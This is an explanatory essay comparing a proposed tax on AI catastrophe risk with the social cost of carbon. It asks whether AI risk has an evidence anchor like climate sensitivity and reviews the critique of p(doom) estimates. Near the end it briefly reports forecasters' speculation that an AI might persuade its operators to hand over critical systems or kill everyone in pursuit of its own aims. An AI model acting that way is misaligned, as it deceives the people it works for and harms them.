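# Whether AI catastrophe risk has an equivalent of climate sensitivity on which to base a damage price

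## How a price on future damage is built, for carbon and for AI

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the value today, in money, of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Officials use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost, and a carbon tax set at the SCC would charge emitters for the harm they cause. The SCC depends on a physical quantity called equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), which is how much the Earth's surface warms in the long run when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

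Researchers have begun to ask whether taxes could also charge AI companies for the risks they impose on everyone else, including the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. The tax rate would depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the companies' conduct changes that likelihood. Most estimates of the likelihood come from asking people for their judgement. The question is whether a price on AI catastrophe can be based on anything firmer, as the carbon price is based on equilibrium climate sensitivity, and how far anyone should trust the price if it can't.

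### Externalities and corrective taxes

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders without compensation. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples. A factory makes too much smoke because its neighbours, rather than its owner, bear part of the cost. A corrective tax, often called a Pigouvian tax, charges the owner for that part. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the ideal rate as the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If the tax is lower than that, part of the harm stays unpriced.

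A tax also needs a measurable base, and for AI, Faivre and Cen mention electricity, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) and computing power. They count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities because developers keep the gains from frontier systems while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk. But they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". This is a problem because the tax rate should equal the harm per unit.

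### The carbon chain

William Nordhaus published the first estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC) in 1992, according to *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a detailed official version, and Canada adopted the same figures as interim guidance. The US government has since dropped them. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies that count emissions to satisfy the courts not to convert them into money, on the grounds that the uncertainties were too great. The method is still the best example of how such a price works.

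The carbon price relies on expert judgement from its first step, a forecast of population, income and emissions to the year 2300. No data reach that far, so EPA combines statistical models with formal surveys of experts. Ten specialists in long-run energy projections answered test questions with known answers, then supplied the ranges for emissions. In the income projections, the weight on experts' judgement rises from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200.

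The next links are physical. A climate model works out how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the oceans and plants take up, then how much extra heat the remaining gas traps, then how far the surface warms. ECS enters at the last of these steps. To a good approximation, long-run warming from carbon dioxide alone is

warming = ECS × log₂(C / C₀),

where C is the concentration of the gas and C₀ is the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million. At 420 parts per million, one and a half times the old level, the logarithm is about 0.58. An ECS of 3°C then gives about 1.8°C of eventual warming, an ECS of 2.5°C about 1.5°C, and an ECS of 4°C about 2.3°C. Those three values are the best estimate and the ends of the "likely" range that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave in 2021 after weighing several lines of evidence.

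A damage function then converts degrees of warming into lost welfare or output. This step relies on statistics rather than physics. EPA uses three damage functions and averages the results. For one of them, researchers at the Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of universities and analysts, used death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's people to estimate how death rates change when a place has an unusually hot or cold year. They adjusted the response for income and for the ways people adapt, then applied it to about 25,000 regions under future temperatures. Many of those places and temperatures are outside the range of the data. Bauer and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which the share of output lost equals aT + bT² for warming T. They fit it to three families of damage estimates because it is hard to know which family is right.

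EPA also puts a money value on deaths, using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people or governments will pay to cut small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. The VSL is about $10 million for the United States in 2020. EPA scales it to average income for other countries, so a death in a poor country adds fewer dollars to the SCC than a death in a rich one. Surveys and wage data can inform a VSL, but they cannot show whether this is the right way to add up deaths across countries.

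Most of the damage lies decades or centuries ahead, so the last link is discounting. EPA uses a formula from Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is how much people prefer welfare now to welfare later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. EPA chooses ρ and η so that the resulting rates match evidence from government bonds. The bond yields are data, but using them to decide how much a great-grandchild's loss counts is an ethical choice. Lowering the near-term rate from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples the SCC for a tonne emitted in 2020, from $120 to $340, with a 2% rate giving $190. In Bauer and colleagues' model, discounting likewise accounts for most of the uncertainty in near-term carbon prices.

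None of this yet gives a price per tonne. To get one, EPA runs the whole model twice, once as a baseline and once with an extra pulse of emissions in a single year and everything else the same. The second run has slightly more warming in every later year, and slightly more damage. The SCC is the expected value of those differences, discounted and added up, over thousands of random draws for the uncertain parameters. Leaving out the timing, the price is a product of three rates:

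damage per degree × degrees per unit of concentration × concentration per tonne.

The world's total climate bill appears nowhere in that product.

### The AI chain

An AI damage price would start from an activity a regulator can count. The obvious candidate is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the FLOPs each company uses among possible bases for a Pigouvian tax, though for efficiency rather than to address catastrophe risk. Training compute makes systems more capable, and companies then deploy those systems or use them internally. The next step is to estimate the probability that this leads to extinction or to a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive. The last step is to multiply that probability by the loss, expressed in money.

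| Step | Carbon | What the carbon step rests on | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tonnes emitted | Statistics and expert judgement | Training compute, capability, deployment |
| Response | Concentration, then warming, through ECS | Physics | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
| Loss | Damage function | Econometrics, extended beyond the data | Deaths and lost output if the catastrophe happens |
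| Money | VSL and discounting | Market data and ethical choices | Much the same tools |

The bottom row is the easiest to carry over, and discounting may even trouble AI less. If a catastrophe would come within twenty years, a 2% discount rate shrinks the loss by only a third, whereas it shrinks a loss two centuries away by 98%. (Anyone who counts the generations that extinction would prevent brings the long horizon back.)

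The two chains diverge at the response row. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so one price can cover power stations and cattle ranches once their gases are in common units. The effect of a FLOP depends on its use, because the same amount of computing could train a weather model, a dangerous system, or a system that helps to contain dangerous ones.

It is not even clear whether making compute more expensive would reduce AI risk or increase it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who each divide their spending between performance and safety. When a regulator raises the price of compute for all of them, they cut back on both. Safety improves only if it is more sensitive to spending on safety than to spending on performance; otherwise the outcome gets worse. The model is stylised, and the paper does not estimate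 which case holds in the real world. Still, there is no comparable doubt that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the Earth.

### Total expected loss and price per unit

Suppose x is the amount of AI activity, p(x) the probability of catastrophe at that level, and L the loss if it happens. The total expected loss is

p × L.

That needs two numbers, and somebody who has settled on both can stop there. A corrective tax needs the extra expected loss from one more unit of x. If the catastrophe is equally bad however much computing led up to it, as extinction would be, L is a constant and the tax is

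(dp/dx) × L,

where dp/dx is the change in probability per unit of activity. (If extra activity also made the catastrophe worse, a further term, p × dL/dx, would join it.) Knowing p does not settle dp/dx.

The overall probability of catastrophe, p, does not determine how much expected damage a single training run adds. Suppose p is 10%, a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and companies carry out 1,000 large training runs. If every run contributes equally, each adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, or 800,000 expected deaths. If the whole risk comes from the ten runs that pass some threshold of capability, each of those adds 80 million expected deaths and the other 990 should not be taxed. If a rival would carry out the same run anyway, the marginal effect of one company's run is zero. All three cases are consistent with a p of 10%, but a tax set for one would be badly wrong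 in the others.

Most published valuations use the first kind of calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate human extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of total consumption every year. The 10% is an assumption, and the result does not give a charge per FLOP. Another of the paper's scenarios does include a slope: extinction risk rises with consumption per head, and avoiding that risk would be worth giving up almost all consumption. But the slope is also assumed, and it relates risk to consumption per head rather than to an activity that an AI tax could target.

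The mathematician Timothy Gowers comes nearer to the form a price requires. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation multiplies a change in probability by a loss, with mathematicians' effort as the activity that produces the change. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on whether mathematicians could achieve that reduction.

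Economic theory shows where the missing term would enter a price. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which models how reliance on AI could make an economy fragile, derives an optimal tax on using AI in place of human thinking. The part of the tax that covers systemic risk combines the rate at which the risk rises with fragility, the rate at which fragility rises with AI use, and the size of the loss. Splitting the slope into two factors is also useful for catastrophe, where dp/dx becomes the capability gained per unit of compute times the probability of catastrophe added per unit of capability. Researchers can measure the first factor with benchmarks, but the second is contested, and the formula does not provide its value.

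Like ECS, dp/dx is a response coefficient, which describes how much an outcome changes for a given change in a measured cause. An AI equivalent of ECS would have to provide a value for dp/dx, or at least limit its range enough to bound the price.

### What would count as an anchor

An anchor, as the word applies here, is evidence, independent of forecasters' opinions, that limits how far a parameter can reasonably vary. It need not fix the parameter exactly. ECS remains uncertain by more than a degree, and the carbon price still benefits from knowing that it is neither 0.3°C nor 30°C. Four tests separate an anchor from a number that merely looks like one:

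1. Is the quantity well defined? A scientist who puts ECS at 2.5°C and another who puts it at 4°C disagree about the same thing.
2. Does it stay stable while people measure it? Building a thermometer does not alter the climate's response to carbon dioxide. A company that finds a dangerous behaviour in its model will usually try to remove it.
3. Do independent kinds of evidence bear on it? Agreement means more when the methods could have failed in different ways.
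4. Can new data correct it? The IPCC's likely range for ECS ran from 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013 and from 2.5°C to 4°C in 2021.

The numbers now in public use for AI catastrophe are mostly elicited probabilities, obtained by asking people or AI models for their judgement. The best known is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term developed among AI researchers and on online forums, and people who quote a p(doom) often have different outcomes and dates in mind. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising after a warning from the AI company Anthropic. The economics writer Tim Harford calls the term "suddenly mainstream". His article *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that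 AI kills all humans above 10%. Harford suggests that such figures are close to made up.

The carbon price also uses expert elicitation, so the method can't be dismissed in general. A careful survey can define the event and the date, which deals with the first test. It can also give its experts practice questions with known answers, as EPA's sources did, though this tests the experts rather than the forecast itself. An elicited probability cannot, by definition, be its own anchor. A person who states a p(doom) of 10% has also, in effect, run the model only once, and a price needs a second run with one more unit of AI activity.

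People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows from it. Some hold that AI risk has no equivalent of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), because nothing yet observed ties a measured cause to the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Others answer that the parts of the carbon price that go beyond physics are also only loosely based on evidence, so the comparison makes the carbon price look better founded than it is. A more optimistic group expects measured AI capabilities, and models that estimate each step leading to a harm, to provide an empirical basis for a price. Others think the pooled judgement of many forecasters is good enough to set a price without one.

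## What limits the range of climate sensitivity

Carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat to space. When its concentration doubles, the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance again. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) therefore depends on two numbers: the initial imbalance, which climate scientists call the forcing, and the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms, which is the strength of its restoring feedback. In symbols,

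ECS = F / λ,

with F in watts per square metre and λ in watts per square metre per degree. In 2020 a group of 25 climate scientists published the most thorough estimate of both so far. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, put F at about 4.0 and λ at about 1.3, which gives an ECS of about 3.1°C.

Most of F comes from physics that scientists can check in a laboratory. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light at known wavelengths, and detailed calculations of that absorption give 2.9 watts per square metre for a doubling of its concentration. The upper atmosphere cools within months, which adds 0.9, and quick adjustments lower down add another 0.2. The total is uncertain by about 0.5 either way.

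λ is harder. A warmer object radiates more heat, and if nothing else changed the Earth would shed about 3.2 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. Dividing 4.0 by 3.2 gives a warming of roughly 1.2°C. But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and even after allowing for a partly offsetting change in how temperature falls with height, this takes 1.15 off the 3.2. Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces and take off 0.30. Clouds take off about 0.45, and they are the main reason anyone still argues about the total. What remains is 1.3.

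### Why high values are hard to exclude

Suppose water vapour, ice and clouds together cancel a fraction f of the planet's basic restoring effect. Then

ECS = 1.2 / (1 − f).

An f of 0.5 gives an ECS of 2.4°C, 0.6 gives 3.0°C, 0.7 gives 4.0°C and 0.8 gives 6.0°C, so equal steps in f produce growing steps in warming. Knowing f to within 0.1 either way therefore gives a fairly tight lower limit on ECS and a loose upper one. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this relationship to explain why published distributions for ECS have a long tail towards high values. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, described their explanation when the paper came out. Sherwood and colleagues' estimate of λ, 1.3 with a standard error of 0.44, produces the same skew. Adding the standard error lowers ECS to 2.3°C, while subtracting it raises ECS to 4.7°C.

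Research on feedbacks can still narrow the range of ECS. Hannart (2009) replied to Roe and Baker that, on their own assumptions, narrowing the spread in feedbacks narrows the spread in ECS almost in proportion. In the formula, narrowing the range of f from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65 reduces the width of the ECS range from 1.6°C to just under 0.8°C. After several such challenges, Roe and Armour (2011) re-examined the assumptions behind the skew and noted that both observations and simulations yield highly skewed distributions. The two points are compatible, because better knowledge of feedbacks shrinks the whole range but leaves the upper half wider than the lower half.

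### The range from 1979 to 2013

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made an early ECS estimate of 4 to 6°C, and the physicist Gilbert Plass lowered it to about 3°C in the 1950s, according to ClimateBrink's *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025). The range that became standard dates from 1979, when the US National Academy of Sciences asked the meteorologist Jule Charney to check whether climate models were sound. Charney's panel of nine had two main groups of models, one giving between 2 and 3°C and the other nearly 4°C. The panel widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5°C to allow for what the models might have missed, but didn't estimate how likely ECS was to fall within it.

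The IPCC later raised the bottom of the range to 2°C, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. By then it gave the range a probability of at least 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that the true value was outside. So after 34 years the limits were the same as Charney's, though scientists could now say roughly how much to trust them. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save an average of $10 trillion, provided governments made the best use of the knowledge.

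The range of ECS was hard to narrow partly because no single kind of evidence is enough to determine it, and few scientists fully understand more than one or two kinds. Earlier studies often relied on one kind and overestimated how much it could show. Sherwood and colleagues instead asked what would have to be true, across all the evidence, for ECS to be very low or very high.

### Three lines of evidence

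**Feedback processes.** Scientists can study each feedback separately in today's climate, using satellite observations, basic theory, global climate models and much finer simulations of individual clouds. Sherwood and colleagues divided clouds into six types and estimated the feedback from each. As the air warms, high clouds rise and low clouds over tropical oceans thin out, and both changes add to warming. Tropical storm clouds probably spread less, which reduces warming. The researchers checked the total feedback against satellite records of how the planet's energy balance varies from year to year, in case they had missed a process.

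On this evidence alone, ECS has a median of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. Where it falls in that range depends on clouds. With the other feedbacks at their central values, clouds would have to cool the planet by about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of warming to give an ECS of 2°C, and warm it by about 0.86 to give 4.5°C. The best estimate is that they warm it by 0.45, which is closer to the value for 4.5°C. The feedback evidence therefore practically excludes an ECS under 1.5°C but only weakly limits high values.

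**Warming since the nineteenth century.** The planet has warmed by about 1°C, and the forcing over the same period is partly known. Comparing 1861–1880 with 2006–2018, a simple estimate is

ECS = F × warming so far / (forcing so far − heat still going into the ocean).

Aerosols are the weak point. These small particles from burning fuel mostly cool the planet, offsetting some of the warming from carbon dioxide. In round numbers, with 1°C of warming, a net forcing of 2.2 and 0.6 still going into the ocean, the formula gives an ECS of 2.5°C. If aerosols cool more strongly and the net forcing is only 1.6, the same warming implies an ECS of 4°C.

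A second complication, appreciated only recently, is that the ocean has warmed unevenly, with little warming in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. Warming in the western Pacific, where air rises, tends to increase low cloud and the loss of heat to space, while warming in the eastern Pacific tends to reduce low cloud. If the cooler regions eventually catch up, as models and evidence from past climates suggest, some of the damping seen so far will disappear. Correcting for this "pattern effect" raises the most likely ECS from 2.5°C to 3.8°C. With the correction, the historical record is strong evidence against a low ECS but leaves the upper end almost unconstrained. Starting from the assumption that every value up to 20°C is equally likely, it gives a 5–95% range of 2.8 to 18.6°C.

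**Past climates.** At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 3 to 7°C colder than in the millennia before industrialization. Air trapped in ice cores shows how much greenhouse gas there was. The most likely ECS based on cold periods is about 2.5°C. An ECS of 6°C would require cooling at the extreme end of the estimates and ice sheets that had less than half the effect most studies find.

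Researchers also used a warm period in the Pliocene, about three million years ago, to estimate ECS. It was around 3°C warmer than the pre-industrial world, with carbon dioxide near 375 parts per million, which is 0.40 of a doubling from 284 parts per million. Other greenhouse gases raise the effect by a factor of about 1.4, slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets by about 1.5, and a small correction for incomplete adjustment by 1.06. Dividing 3°C by the product of these four numbers gives about 3.4°C, close to the 3.2°C that Sherwood and colleagues got from the full calculation, which accounts for uncertainty. But if carbon dioxide was nearer 330 parts per million, ECS could be far higher.

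| Evidence | Central estimate | What it counts against most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback processes | 3.1°C | Low values | Clouds |
| Warming since 1861–1880 | 3.8°C | Low values | Aerosols, uneven ocean warming |
| Ice-age climates | 2.5°C | High values | Size of the cooling, effect of ice sheets and dust |
| Pliocene warmth | 3.2°C | Low values, modestly | Carbon dioxide levels, slow feedbacks |

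### How the lines combine

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It starts with a prior, the probability given to each possible value beforehand, and multiplies it by a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. When the lines of evidence are independent, their likelihoods multiply:

probability of a value given everything ∝ prior × feedback likelihood × historical likelihood × past-climate likelihood.

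Lines of evidence can narrow the range without agreeing on a central estimate. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of one line that puts ECS above 3°C and another that puts it between 0 and 4°C. Together they leave only 3 to 4°C.

In their evidence from past climates, an ECS of 6°C scores about 0.35 on the ice-age evidence and about 0.4 on the Pliocene evidence, on a scale where the best-fitting value scores 1. Neither score is low enough to rule out 6°C. If the two lines of evidence are independent, the scores can be multiplied, which gives about 0.14. But if both scores came from the same mistake, such as a temperature record that both studies had misread, the Pliocene evidence would add almost nothing and 6°C would keep a score of about 0.35. Independence therefore matters more than the number of studies, because a hundred papers that share an error provide roughly as much evidence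 as one.

With all the evidence, the 66% range is 2.6 to 3.9°C and the 5–95% range is 2.3 to 4.7°C. Sherwood and colleagues then removed parts of the evidence and changed their assumptions to see how much the ranges changed.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without feedback processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
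| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without warm past climates | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| More room for surprises in each line | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |
| Prior with all values up to 20°C equally likely | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The low end of the range hardly changes when evidence is left out. Without the whole historical record, or without all the research on clouds, the 5th percentile is still 2.0°C. The high end is less certain and depends heavily on evidence from past climates, without which the 95th percentile rises from 4.7 to 6.4°C. Sherwood and colleagues widened the 66% range to 2.3–4.5°C and the 5–95% range to 2.0–5.7°C to allow for the variations they thought plausible. They put the chance of an ECS above 4.5°C at 7% in the main calculation and at up to 18% in the variations. Nearly all the progress since 2013 came from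 raising the bottom of the range.

The three lines of evidence may not be fully independent. Climate models help to interpret all of them, and the people who build the models know how much the world has warmed, so they may have dropped versions that disagreed with the record. Sherwood and colleagues tried to limit this problem by supporting each feedback with evidence that did not depend on a model's overall sensitivity. They also looked for errors that could affect several lines at once, and found that the effects of many such errors offset each other. For instance, if F is larger than scientists think, the historical estimate of ECS is too high but the estimate from past climates is too low.

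They found one possible error that would not cancel out, which is that the uneven warming of the Pacific might be a lasting response to carbon dioxide rather than a temporary one. If so, the models are missing a cooling feedback, and both the feedback evidence and the historical evidence put ECS too high. A rough calculation suggests that this would have a limited effect on the range. From those two lines of evidence alone, the 5–95% range is 2.2 to 6.9°C if they are independent and 2.1 to 7.4°C if they share this error. The two lines also have many separate errors, so the shared one is a small part of the total.

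An ECS of 1.5°C would therefore need several unrelated errors in the evidence at once. Changes in clouds would have to reduce warming, contrary to the satellite and modelling evidence. Aerosols would need to have had almost no cooling effect, or the Pacific pattern would have to be permanent. Scientists would also need to have overestimated both the cold of the ice age and the warmth of the Pliocene, or badly misjudged how feedbacks change between climates. An ECS well above 4.5°C would also need errors in all three lines of evidence, but smaller and more plausible ones.

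### Where judgement remains

Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that their result is partly subjective. They write that "there is no such thing as a purely observational estimate of climate sensitivity", because every observation needs a model to connect it to ECS. They chose the widths of many error bars themselves. For the pattern effect, the simulations they preferred gave an average correction of 0.6, but they used 0.5 with a wider margin in case the models were wrong. They left out a warm episode 56 million years ago because they had no good basis for estimating how feedbacks differed then.

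The choice of prior affects the range more than any other judgement. The main calculation lets each feedback take any value in a broad range, independently of the others, which makes a very high ECS unlikely from the start. The alternative, in the last row of the table, treats all values of ECS up to 20°C as equally likely. This assumes in advance that the feedbacks tend to offset one another, which nobody has a reason to believe, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Sherwood and colleagues prefer the first prior but still consider the second reasonable. The top of the 66% range differs by 0.6°C between the two.

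The wider bounds also depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide which variations are plausible. Sherwood and colleagues left out the case that uses no evidence from past climates. They also left out a calculation that drops the feedback evidence and uses the flatter prior, which gives a 66% range of 2.8 to 5.2°C. Their reason is sensible, since that calculation discards much of what is known about climate physics, but including it would raise the upper limit.

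Two of the same scientists have since tried to make these choices more open. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025) accept that any analysis relies on subjective decisions. They propose a way to combine the judgements of several experts, with each expert's assumptions stated as explicit priors.

An older approach was to ask climate scientists directly for their estimates. *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) was an early study of this kind, and others followed over the next fifteen years. The approach is appealing because experts know about flaws in the models that the models' own output can't reveal. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2012) questioned whether a set of probabilities can capture what an expert knows. In a 2014 talk,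 *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, who had helped to start this line of work, warned that elicitation is not a low-cost alternative to doing the research.

The 2020 assessment still contains a great deal of what could loosely be called elicited opinion, but the opinions are about smaller questions. Ten more years of satellite data could show that an expert misjudged the error bar on tropical low clouds, and other experts can replace that one judgement and rerun the calculation. Critics have much less to check or revise when an expert gives only a probability for ECS as a whole.

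### Estimates since 2020

The IPCC's 2021 assessment drew heavily on this work. It gave a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, though Marvel and Webb point out that the panel had only medium confidence in the 5°C upper bound.

In 2025 a working group that the US Department of Energy had hired to challenge mainstream climate science criticised the central estimate of climate sensitivity. ClimateBrink's reply defended a value near 3°C and said Sherwood and colleagues' paper was still the most comprehensive assessment. The independent researcher Nic Lewis has long argued for lower values. Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity*, praises Lewis's work but faults him for not asking why it keeps giving results that many other experts find implausible. Even a careful method can give too low a value if it starts from an assumption that pushes the answer down.

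By contrast, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues put ECS at 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, in 2023. According to *Climate Sensitivity*, by the blogger justdean, they relied largely on the change from glacial to interglacial climates. Ice age evidence also does the most to limit the top of Sherwood and colleagues' range, so this disagreement is more serious than one based on a weaker line of evidence would be. Even so, Hansen's lower limit of 3.6°C lies inside the IPCC's likely range.

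Newer studies have mostly stayed close to 3°C. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) builds on the idea that models whose temperature fluctuates more strongly and persistently tend to have a higher ECS, so the real fluctuations might reveal the real ECS. The correlation was 0.63 across 18 models of one generation but only 0.40 across 23 models of the next. Adding each model's estimated response to carbon dioxide over 55 years recovered some of the lost information and gave a central value of 3.00°C, with a 66% range of 2.17 to 3.83°C. This is useful support, but it shouldn't count as a fully independent line of evidence, because it relies on climate models to translate the observations into an ECS. Sherwood and colleagues left similar studies out of their main calculation partly for that reason. Including them would have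 raised the range by only 0.1°C.

The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the question of whether the climate is more sensitive than scientists thought. *Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years* (Boardman, Clarke et al., 2026) included those years in its estimate of the transient climate response, which measures warming over decades rather than centuries. The result was about 1.8°C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate. But *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reported on a new way of grading climate models that favours the ones scientists had set aside for simulating too much warming. If that grading is right, existing policies lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C. Two studies can reach such different conclusions partly because models disagree more than they used to. Their equilibrium climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to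 4.7°C in one generation and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in the next, so an estimate based on models alone would have become less certain.

### ECS on the four tests

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is well defined, although defining it took some work. It is the warming that would eventually result if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there for many centuries while the ice sheets remained unchanged, which will never happen. Sherwood and colleagues used a more practical stand-in, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In models, ECS is about 6% higher than this on average, with a margin of 20% either way. Their 66% range for ECS is 2.6 to 4.1°C. If the ice sheets and other slow parts of the Earth also respond, the warming may be about one and a half times as large. Some past disagreements came from mixing up these quantities. Researchers can convert between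 them and compare results once they say which one they mean.

Measuring climate sensitivity does not change it, but it varies somewhat with the state of the climate. Feedbacks can be stronger or weaker in a very cold or very warm climate, and a second doubling of carbon dioxide probably warms the planet slightly more than the first. Scientists have to correct for this when they use the ice ages to estimate the response to today's emissions. The corrections are uncertain, but they are based on physics.

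The greatest strength of equilibrium climate sensitivity is that we can estimate it from independent kinds of evidence. Estimates from cloud physics, thermometer records and ancient ice can all be wrong, but mostly for different reasons. The main shared source of error is the pattern of surface warming in the Pacific, and Sherwood and colleagues could at least identify it and estimate how much it might matter.

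New data can correct estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), but slowly, and the delay is worst when ECS is high. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) tested how well a statistical method could recover a known ECS from artificial records of future temperature and ocean heat, generated with a simple climate model. It also tracked the transient climate response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. With a true ECS of 3°C, simulated observations from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the 5–95% range for ECS by 42% and the range for the transient response by 65%.

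With a true ECS near 5°C, even observations up to 2100 left the central estimate off by about 16% and the 5–95% range 2.9°C wide, compared with 1.16°C for a low ECS. A high ECS is harder to estimate because the deep ocean takes about two hundred years to adjust to a change, while the upper ocean takes about ten. The slow response makes up about 56% of the eventual warming in a high-sensitivity world and about 42% in a low-sensitivity one, so when sensitivity is high, more of the evidence appears after 2100.

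These results are probably optimistic. Bauer and colleagues used the same model to generate the artificial records and to interpret them, so they didn't test their method on a climate that works differently from the model. They also kept the feedbacks constant, and expect that letting them vary would slow the learning. The transient response is a more promising basis for a carbon price, because in the simulations scientists could estimate it precisely by 2100 whatever the true ECS was, and because it governs most of the warming that people alive today will see.

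## The view that AI risk has nothing comparable

Scientists can put limits on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) because clouds, thermometer records and ancient ice all provide evidence about it. A number of critics believe that no such evidence exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are highly misleading as a guide for governments because nobody has yet given a sceptic a good reason to accept any particular figure, though they allow that this could change. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or as help for a private company, and they don't think it wrong in principle to give a probability for something that can happen only once.

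### Three ways to justify a probability

In their account, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but the choice matters less in some fields than in others. Estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in geopolitics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has far less precedent than geopolitical events do.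 People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether developers will build a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) or lose control of it.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Anyone who treats AI as one more technology will estimate a tiny probability of catastrophe, because no technology has ended the world so far, while treating it as a strong society meeting a weak one, as the Spanish met the Aztecs, leads to a high probability. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem when they use the ice ages to learn about the present, but they can calculate a correction for the ice sheets because the planet and the physics are the same. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar correction for the differences between the Spanish conquest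 and AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only unknown is which bust holds it. Few real situations are this simple, though astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts. Several researchers have tried to predict how much computing a human-level AI system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain and estimating how much a brain uses. Even a correct answer would only help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it. AI researchers have no counterpart to ECS = F / λ, which climate scientists use to work out what to measure and what follows from the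 measurements.

The remaining option is judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining that basis. They looked at the reasons participants gave in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, where estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and found mostly speculation. Participants suggested that an AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A good track record might still justify some trust in a forecaster, but nobody can build a useful record on events this rare.

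They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment.

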